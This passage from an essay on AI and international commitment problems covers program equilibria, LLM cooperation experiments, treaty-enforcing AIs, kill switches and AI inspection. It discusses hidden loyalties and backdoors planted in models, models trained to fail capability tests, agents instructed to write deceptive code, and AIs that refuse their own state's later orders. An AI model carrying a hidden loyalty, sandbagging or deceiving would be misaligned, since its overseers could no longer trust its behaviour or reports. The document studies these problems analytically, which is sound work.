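In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) extended the result to outcomes that need a shared lottery. In one example, two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give up, both get nothing. When the players randomise separately with the same probabilities, each can average at most about 3.1. If a joint coin toss decides who gives up, each averages 5. Binding both sides to a lottery could also help when rivals can't split a prize, such as a holy site. Clifton points out that the loser would otherwise have no reason to accept the result.

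Conditional promises can also be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. They also describe a divorcing couple in which each spouse can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If each lawyer knows the other's type, hiring a flexible lawyer is never the worse choice.

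Two programs can cooperate without identical code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that programs can also cooperate robustly by simulating each other. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

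Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, all these results assume that the program's choices are carried out. Tennenholtz notes that the computer only works out each player's move and need not be the authority that carries it out. A government could publish a program that never chooses a surprise attack, then tell a general to launch one. To bind the government, the program itself would have to control the weapons or the money. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

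### Tests with language models

Reading an opponent's code used to be too difficult to be useful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that received each other's code, the top finishers ignored that code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that language models could do much better. The researchers showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. The models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

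The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let them rewrite the programs after seeing their opponent's code. They told some agents to avoid deception and others to deceive when it benefited them. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but didn't score much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round. After that, they relied more on the opponent's past behavior.

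This is only weak evidence that visible code can bind anyone. Each match lasted ten rounds, so agents could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't require seeing any code. Newer models probably read code more accurately than o4-mini, but a state's advisor would have to understand far larger programs, written by a rival that wanted to mislead it.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation between six AI models, each told to maximise its own points. The models played four dilemmas, games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved on average.

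| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One game, no support | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a long record of past behaviour | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a short record | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves, and voted on which to use. When the researchers simulated users switching to the most successful models, cooperation under contracts and mediators became almost complete. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own interest, so they did not need to care about each other to use contracts and mediators well. But the game made the contract payments automatically, and agents could not overrule a mediator once they had delegated to it. Rival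 states would have to build their own way to enforce payments and make delegation binding.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* has the same limitation, because its simulated environment enforces the agents' joint plan. The agents propose actions and then decide whether to commit to the plan, which takes effect only if everyone commits. Agents trained this way earned more than agents trained by several other methods.

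### A successor built to keep the treaty

The rivals could instead jointly build a new AI whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". Unlike a program that matches code, such an AI could interpret the treaty in situations its drafters hadn't foreseen. It would have no loyalty to A or B, so neither leader could persuade it to favour their side.

An AI's ability to enforce an agreement between two states would depend on what it controlled. If it only reported violations, a state could ignore it as easily as a treaty. If it ran part of each state's defences, it could refuse to take part in an attack, but the attacking state might keep other forces in reserve. If it had more force than either state, it could bind both, and it would then be close to a world government in military matters.

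Using an AI to make a treaty binding would require a reliable way to give the AI a lasting goal, and a way for each side to check that the other hadn't planted a hidden loyalty in it. The treaty would also have to bind the AI's successors. Powerful AI systems will probably help design later ones, and Patell and Guest point out that an AI that would never break a promise might still help build one that would. Each generation would have to refuse to create a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult, and warn that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

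Rivals might also lack the time to build transparent successors. Clifton argues that if these are slow and difficult to design, a side that stops to build one could fall dangerously far behind. He adds that partly improving the ability to make commitments could make conflict worse, because threats would also become more credible.

### Restraint by the stronger side

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call this strategy restraint. One way to pursue it is to send costly signals, which they divide into four kinds according to when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later.

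| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass leaders who broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Assets left with a third party |

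The troops and the base are familiar ways to show resolve, but sunk and instalment costs work badly as signals of restraint, because a state that plans to break its promise has more reason to incur them. In the example at the start of this section, an A that would keep its word gets 65 if B believes it and 50 if B attacks, so it would give up as much as 15 to be believed. An A that intends to take everything tomorrow gets 100 if B believes it, so it would give up as much as 50 and could match any cost the honest A would accept.

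Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what A will want to do tomorrow. If A would gain 35 by breaking the promise but lose 40, even a ruthless A will keep it, so B doesn't have to find out whether A is honest.

Patell and Guest raise two objections to their own proposals. The first is that power may shift so far that today's penalties become trivial. Suppose A promised B 35% of tomorrow's prize, and AI raises the value of that prize from 100 to 1,000. A would then gain 350 by breaking its promise, so a penalty of 40 would no longer deter it. Other countries might also no longer be able to punish A, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

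Their other objection is that intentions may shift. A country can elect new leaders, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Suppose a preventive war would leave B 20 points worse off than lasting peace, and domination by A would leave it 100 points worse off. In Patell and Guest's model, B will attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive and break its word, even if B rightly trusts A's present leaders completely.

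#### Rules inside the AI

A stronger approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", in which one rival acts now to make it impossible for itself to dominate the other later. For example, a country could build AI systems that can't or won't design decisive weapons. But AI that speeds up research in general may lead to such weapons anyway, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

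In one version, developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could train their models to follow the same principle, and the government could require a public process for changing it.

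The clause would bind the AI and, at most, hinder the government. Current training doesn't reliably make models follow their specifications. Patell and Guest also note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A government that wanted to break its promise could therefore retrain a copy. They see the clause mainly as a modest signal, which would be stronger if removing it were slow and public.

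Laws that restrict a leader's power to start a war could add to the signal, but they would need careful drafting to cover AI weapons. A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by autonomous systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

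#### Escrow and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, A would leave something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke its promise. In the example, a deposit of 40 would be enough. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips, because the United States could house them in a country it didn't control and still use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

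A deposit of money would stop binding A once A got it back, but chips could stay abroad indefinitely. Choosing the right amount is harder, since a deposit large enough to matter after a huge jump in wealth may be politically impossible today. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as something AI wouldn't make more abundant. A could also try to recover the deposit by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

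An automatic penalty would need no third party. A sensor network might cut the power to A's military data centres if it detected that A had launched a first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine could act faster than the Council, but B might fake the evidence of an attack in order to disable A's computers. A might also build new data centres that the network couldn't shut off.

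Weapons could also have built-in limits. For example, a missile could disable itself over a rival's territory. American nuclear weapons already have locks that stop an individual officer from using them without authorisation, but the locks don't stop the government, which has the codes.

Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to abuse that power. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure, since reducing its fear slightly might be enough to prevent an attack. The promise might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

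### Exchanging hostages

Rulers once sent their children to live at a rival's court, where the children would suffer if the family broke its word. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has proposed something similar with computers. His team's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a future the team recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

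The world would keep building data centres during the delay, so a race that began after the deal collapsed might use ten or a hundred times as much computing power as one that began today. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy whatever the other has built since the deal. In an interview in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he suggests that each side could hold kill switches for the other's new computers, or that the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Destroying a data centre in a third country need not kill anyone, and would be less likely to start a world war than bombing a rival's homeland.

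Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like the whole plan happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, he estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers the alternatives worse.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that its threat would work. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres, but it would have to act quickly. The critique uses the plan's estimates that computing power would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040 and that each tenfold increase makes AI's self-improvement about five times faster. Self-improvement that would have taken a year could then take less than a day.

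China might also decide not to act, because the United States could destroy China's data centres in return. Forethought compares this with nuclear deterrence, where fear of retaliation discourages the first strike. In Kokotajlo's plan, the same fear would discourage the punishment that is supposed to keep both sides honest. China's computing power would also fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, because each side would keep its computers from before the deal and the United States had far more of them.

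Suppose A and B each hold property worth 40 that belongs to the other, and A breaks its promise to give B 35. If B destroys A's property, A will destroy B's, and B will have lost 75 instead of 35. B's threat is therefore credible only if B cares enough about preventing what A will do next, or if B can't stop the punishment. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy a rival's data centres without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies.

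Older arrangements have also failed because the parties lacked the will to enforce them. The treaties after the First World War barred German troops from the Rhineland, next to France. When Hitler sent troops there in 1936, France and Britain didn't use force to remove them. Israel and Egypt have had more success in Sinai, where their 1979 peace treaty limits Egyptian forces and international observers monitor compliance.

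A demilitarised zone makes an attack slower and easier to see, so the victim has time to respond, but an attack is still possible. An alliance adds another country that may fight if someone breaks a promise, though the promise is just as easy to break. Devices for AI may not need to make breaking a promise impossible either. In the earlier example, B attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall from 70% to 10%. If hostages or limits on computing power ensured that B could respond while its chance was still 50%, a war tomorrow would be worth 40 to B. A could then give B the whole 100 today, and B could count on at least 140 in total without relying on any promise, which is more than the 130 it expects from attacking now.

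### Obedience against binding

If rival A has just become dominant, it may want to break an old promise to rival B. If A's AI advisor obeys, the advisor's assurances to B were worth no more than A's own. If the advisor refuses, B can rely on those assurances, but the advisor is no longer doing what A wants.

A might choose such an advisor anyway. A would now rather bind itself and get 65 than fight a war and get 50, so a loyal advisor could recommend building an AI that will later refuse A's orders. But if A changes its mind, a loyal advisor could also help it take that AI apart. Loyalty to A doesn't settle whether A's current wishes or its later ones should count. To make the promise binding, A would have to build an AI that gives priority to A's current wishes, and then lose the ability to change it.

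Even a firm refusal wouldn't stop A if its leader could turn to human officers, an older model or a retrained copy instead. The refusal would matter more if AI ran so much of the army that no attack could succeed without it. But that dependence would also make any mistake more dangerous. A might need to change the AI because the treaty had a serious flaw or the AI failed to recognize that B was breaking it. Patell and Guest note that many researchers consider the ability to modify an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents.

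It may therefore be better to build the commitment into something other than the advisor. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggest that secure hardware and cryptography could help with commitment problems. For instance, two rivals could put a lock on their weapons or chips that opens only when both agree. They could then correct a mistake together, but neither could back out alone. A's advisor could remain completely obedient, because no order from A alone could open the lock.

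The lock would also give B a veto. If A discovered a real fault, B could demand a concession before agreeing to fix it, and during a crisis B might refuse. A's leaders would have to accept this veto over machines they might need to defend the country. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should.

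## Can rivals inspect each other's AI systems?

A lock that opens only when both rivals agree won't reassure B unless B can check that it works and that A has no unlocked weapons elsewhere. Kill switches, limits on computing power and treaty-keeping AIs raise the same problem. Inspection could also help rivals who have no treaty. In an earlier example, B risked a war because it didn't know how much A's advisor had improved A's army.

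### What an inspector would need to learn

Suppose A shows B an AI system and claims that it can't design new weapons, will enforce their treaty impartially and controls A's air defences. To believe these claims, B needs to know how capable the system is, whom it serves, what instructions it has and whether A really uses it.

| What B wants to know | How B could check | What could still mislead B |
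|---|---|---|
| How capable the system is | Give it difficult tasks | A may have trained it to fail them |
| Whom it serves | Try it in many situations and study its internal workings | It may act differently in a situation nobody tried |
| What A has told it to do | Read its instructions | A may change them the next day |
| Whether A uses it | Compare the running copy with the inspected one | A may run another system elsewhere |

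Capability tests are better at showing that an AI can do something than that it can't. If A's AI designs a working missile, B knows it has that ability. If it fails, B can't be sure that it was trying. An arms limit requires A to show that its AI can't do something, which is harder to prove.

The easiest thing to check is whether two copies of a model are the same. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single number. If the running copy and the inspected copy have the same hash, they have the same weights. But the inspecting rival has to trust the computer that produces the hash, and a match doesn't show what is running in a second data centre.

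Governments have begun to examine AI systems made by their own companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an American order from June 2026 that asks developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. Developers can decline, and the order doesn't mention testing. A separate government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies cooperate with the inspectors and are subject to the same laws. A rival state would have more to hide, and no court could compel it to open its laboratories.

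### When inspection helps an attacker

An arms race wastes money that both sides could have saved by agreeing not to arm. A state could prove that it wasn't cheating on such an agreement by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help their side win a war. They therefore find the usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete.

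Inspection under an agreement must therefore be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected side keeps its word. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

The model has many rounds, but a single round shows how it works. A and B again dispute a prize worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and A has a 60% chance of winning. A promises not to build an AI that would raise its chance to 90%. If A builds it in secret, A can get 80. If B discovers the project in time, B attacks.

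| Inspection | Chance of catching A | B's chance of winning afterwards | A needs at least | B needs at least | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 40% | 74 | 30 | No |
| Visits to data centres | 75% | 45% | 54 | 35 | Yes |
| A full copy of A's model | 95% | 70% | 50 | 60 | No |

If B had only satellites, A would get 80 by cheating successfully and 50 if caught, an average of 74. B could get 30 by fighting, so together they need 104, which is more than the whole prize. With a full copy of A's model, B would almost certainly catch A cheating, but B could also get 60 by attacking. A can get 50 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, so together they need 110, which is again more than the whole prize.

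Visits to data centres allow a deal because they reveal a lot about cheating and little else. If the visits instead raised B's chance of winning to 65%, B would need 55 and A would need 50, and no form of inspection in the table would allow a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection gave no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This holds even if A could build a decisive weapon quickly and B would respond slowly. B would expect A to arm if there were no deal, and perfect inspection would let B see the project start if A cheated on one, so signing would leave B no worse off. Fast AI progress therefore doesn't rule out an agreement by itself, but it does mean that inspectors need to see more, which is a problem if seeing more gives their side a military advantage.

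In one historical case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not tell whether Iraq feared this or was hiding weapons. Iraq had concealed such programmes before, and much of the evidence of them came out only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. American intelligence agencies therefore saw the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003.

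Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might expose its weaknesses. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in most American–Soviet agreements. They accept that inspections can work where little else is at risk, and some Cold War treaties included inspections.

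### Why AI is harder to inspect than a warship

A warship looks different from a cargo ship, but a model that plans air strikes may look the same as one that plans deliveries. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

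States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology that has overlapping civilian and military uses and is spread across many places, including drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Nuclear technology also has overlapping uses, but it is confined to fewer places, so states have been able to accept intensive inspections.

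Inspecting an AI system can also give the inspector the system, which isn't true of a missile. If B's inspectors copied the weights of A's model, B could run the copy, retrain it to serve B, or search it for inputs that make it fail. If B already had an equally good model, it would gain little from running A's, but it could still look for weaknesses in the system that defended A. A could let B's inspectors study the weights only on A's computers, but A might then tamper with what they saw.

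Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, rivals could agree not to attack each other's power grids, whatever software they own. Such a rule needs no access to anyone's model, but a state learns of a violation only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for a small cyberattack, but much less so for an attack that gave the rival permanent control.

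Their forecast that AI's problems will be insurmountable seems too strong. They hold the quality of monitoring constant to isolate the effect of the technology being monitored, but AI could also change the quality of monitoring, for instance by letting a machine examine secrets that no foreign official could see.

### Shared science and hidden loyalties

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggested that AI could be more transparent than people, so that people could verify to one another that a system works in a particular way. B could rerun a conversation with an AI a thousand times with small changes, which it can't do with A's ambassador. Shulman expected advanced societies to solve many such verification problems eventually. He was less sure that the methods would be ready for the first important decisions about AI, and noted that people might reasonably doubt an AI whose advice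 favoured the company that made it.

In the long run, once both sides know how to build and examine advanced AI, B can test A's claims with its own tools, or train a similar system and see whether it behaves as A says. The first decisions may come while A is still far ahead, when B may have to rely on A's explanation of how A's system works. A could teach B the science, but this would help B catch up. Inspection is therefore likely to be hardest while one side leads, which is also when the other has most reason to consider a preventive attack.

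Even with shared science, an AI could have a hidden loyalty. It would behave as its users expect almost all the time, but serve someone else in particular circumstances. For example, if A and B jointly build an AI to enforce their treaty, one of A's engineers could secretly train it to ignore certain violations by A. A spy, a supplier or an earlier AI that helped with the training could also introduce a hidden loyalty.

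Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty. If the AI misbehaves in one situation in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If it responds to a secret phrase, random tests will almost certainly miss it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can add a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing from outside would find.

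Inspectors do better if they can look inside the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This was one model with one planted goal, and its makers weren't trying to hide that goal from a foreign intelligence service. Still, the successful teams relied on the kind of access that a state would be most reluctant to give a rival.

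Rivals who built an AI together could avoid part of this problem. Both could watch the training from the beginning, keep copies of all the data and examine the weights freely, since neither would be exposing a system of its own. They could not do the same for the secret systems each already relied on.

### A government that distrusted its own supplier

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that a state can distrust even a domestic supplier's influence over an AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

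A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

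Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum signed in June ordered agencies to end contracts with any AI company that repeatedly limits how the government uses its products.

The argument that the appeals court accepted would apply more strongly between rivals. If a supplier's continuing influence over a model is a risk to a government that can regulate and sue the supplier, B has much more reason to worry about a model that A built or can update. The case isn't an example of a hidden loyalty, though, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the California ruling leaves room to doubt that security was the government's only motive.

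### Counting computers

Inspectors could instead monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs, because large data centres are visible from space and take months or years to build. A copied model is easier to hide. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. The plants that produce nuclear material are large and few, but a state could hide the smaller work of turning that material into a bomb at one of many military bases.

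Rough estimates of rivals' computing power already exist. According to Tanner and colleagues, a United Nations scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Rivals could improve such estimates by exchanging sales records and allowing visits to count chips. Tracking computing power is the most mature of the methods, since it needs little access to the models themselves.

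But counting chips doesn't show how they are used. The same computers could run a hospital's software and later train a military model. A state can also use chips outside its territory. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). And if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, a limit that was safe when the rivals signed it may later be too high.

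### Chips that report on themselves

Secure hardware could show how a data centre uses its chips without revealing everything on them. Each chip would keep a record of its work and sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner couldn't read. Inspectors could then check that nobody had used thousands of chips together for a large training run, or that a particular model was still running unchanged.

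Cloud companies already sell a version of this called confidential computing, in which the hardware provides cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. Customers use it mainly to keep their data from the data centre's operator. An arms agreement is harder because A would own the building and could spend years taking chips apart. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken these kinds of protections. Inspectors might add tamper-evident seals, cameras and surprise visits, but those would bring back some of the intrusion the chips were supposed to avoid.

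Each side would also have to trust whoever made the chips. An American chip could secretly let the United States spy on China or shut the chip down. China could insist on using its own chips, but then the United States would worry that those chips were giving false reports. AsiaOne quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips available to it because it was trying to build its own. A common design that both sides could inspect would help, but somebody would still have to check that factories followed it.

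### Inspectors that report only a verdict

An AI inspector might be able to examine all of a rival's records while revealing almost nothing about them. Forethought calls one version of this "automated arms inspection", which would verify a state's compliance without exposing its confidential information. The rivals would first agree on an AI and a fixed list of questions. In a sealed computer, the AI would examine one rival's records and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then report its answers and how confident it was that the rival had shown it everything, and the computer would erase the rival's data.

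This could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because a human inspector can't forget the layout of a base. In the earlier table, it would be like raising the chance of catching A to 95% while leaving B's chance of winning at 40%. Any remaining chance to cheat would be worth only about 52 to A, and B could get 30 by fighting, which would leave plenty of room for a deal.

The rivals would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector could report. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so if B could choose each question after hearing the last answer, it might use them to find a hidden submarine.

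False alarms are another danger. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspection sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent state. Suppose an AI inspector catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 5% of honest cases, and A cheats 10% of the time. In 100 inspections, it would raise on average 9 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones, so a third of its alarms would be wrong. If B attacked after every alarm, a false one could cause a war that neither side had reason to fight. B would do better to ask for another inspection first, if it had time.

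Both sides would also need to know that the inspector had no hidden loyalty. They could examine it more freely than A's own systems, because it would contain no secrets until it began work and needn't be the best AI either side had. However, a weaker inspector might be easier to fool. A could use a more capable model to fabricate years of consistent records, or place the inspector in a copy of A's network with the forbidden project removed.

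AI systems in 2026 can already compare large sets of documents and find contradictions. It is harder to provide the security that rival states would require, which doesn't exist yet. Company audits and legal disputes would be safer places to develop the method, because a leaked secret or a wrong verdict there would not cause a state to lose a war.

### Statements about intentions

B may care most about whether A's leader intends to attack, which no inspection of an AI can settle. If A's advisor honestly says that A has no such plan, B learns only what the advisor believes, and A's leader could still decide to attack later.

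Evidence of A's intentions has to come from things that would be different if A planned to attack. Moving fuel and field hospitals to the border is one example, because an army that intends to stay at home has little use for them there. An AI inspector could look for such preparations in thousands of budgets, orders and shipments. The evidence would still be ambiguous, since peaceful states also prepare for war.

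The inspector could also examine the conversations between A's leader and the advisor. If the leader had asked how to destroy B's submarines without warning, B would want to know. But a careful leader might ask the same question only to understand what B feared. Once leaders knew a rival's inspector would read their questions, they might stop asking them, or take their real plans to human aides. B would then learn less from the inspection, and A's advisor would be worse informed.

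### Where talks between the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have agreed to talk about it, but not to inspect each other's systems. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass calls an earlier attempt at talks under President Biden "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have continued for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part in them, says they are based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

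After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume official talks, the governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

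The governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still used "AI".

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help with later inspections by letting each side understand the other's results, but they would not give either side access to the other's models.

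At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This rule covers behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, but it would be hard to check, because an officer who carefully reviews an AI's plan may look much the same from outside as one who approves it without reading it.

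## Can AI advisors find deals that people miss?

Rivals who could inspect each other's AI and enforce a treaty would still need terms that both preferred to war. Those terms are hardest to find when splitting the prize would destroy its value. Suppose A and B both claim a shrine that is worth 100 to each, and neither will share it. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would do 10 worth of damage to each side, so war is worth 40 to each. If either takes the shrine without a war, the other gets nothing and would rather fight.

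A payment can settle the dispute. If A takes the shrine and pays B 50, each side ends up with 50, which is 10 more than it expects from war. Any payment between 40 and 60 would work, because B needs at least 40 to stay at peace and A would rather fight than pay more than 60. States once made such bargains openly. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

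If A pays the whole 50 at once, B can keep the money and still attack, because a war for the shrine would be worth another 40 to B. B has more reason to keep the peace if A pays a yearly rent that stops when fighting starts, but A would have to keep paying for as long as B was able to attack.

### Trading across issues

A could also compensate B with something other than money. Suppose A holds a river valley worth 30 to A and 60 to B. A could take the shrine and give B the valley. A would gain 100 and lose 30, for a net gain of 70, and B would gain 60. Scholars call this issue linkage, which means negotiating and settling two or more issues together. Here it works better than cash because the valley goes to the side that values it more.

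| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Do both prefer it to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40 | 40 | |
| A takes the shrine | 100 | 0 | No |
| A takes the shrine and pays 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| A takes the shrine, B gets the valley | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| A coin toss decides who gets the shrine | 50 on average | 50 on average | Yes, until the toss |

Even a long list of issues would be easy to settle if both sides' values were known and the issues were independent. Each item would go to the side that valued it more, and a payment would compensate the side that gained less. Finding a good deal becomes difficult when the value of one item depends on another. A port may be worth little to B without the railway that serves it, and the railway may be worth more to A if the two countries also agree on tariffs.

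Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and some negotiations include more than thirty issues. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, climate talks can cover more than 120 agenda items in a few days and give delegates over 100,000 pages to read. An AI advisor that could read all of those pages and estimate how the items affect one another might find a combination of terms that no delegation had time to consider.

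Some historical evidence suggests that linkage works. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers to include trade terms substantially increased the chance of agreement. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

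The dissertation also finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought, suffered fewer invasions when their alliances included trade terms than when they were in other alliances. Their allies also broke the alliance terms less often. But Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found that offers of trade cooperation had no positive effect on alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1859.

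These studies are only indirect evidence about rivals close to war, since states negotiating an alliance already want to cooperate. Poast matched otherwise similar negotiations, but governments may have offered trade mainly when they already expected the talks to succeed, for reasons his data do not capture.

### What a list of demands can reveal

A package deal also depends on knowing what each side values, and rivals have reason to hide this. In the earlier example with a single prize, A learned nothing from B's assurances. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) shows that talk can be informative when there are two issues, because a state can make its claim on one issue believable by giving up its claim on the other.

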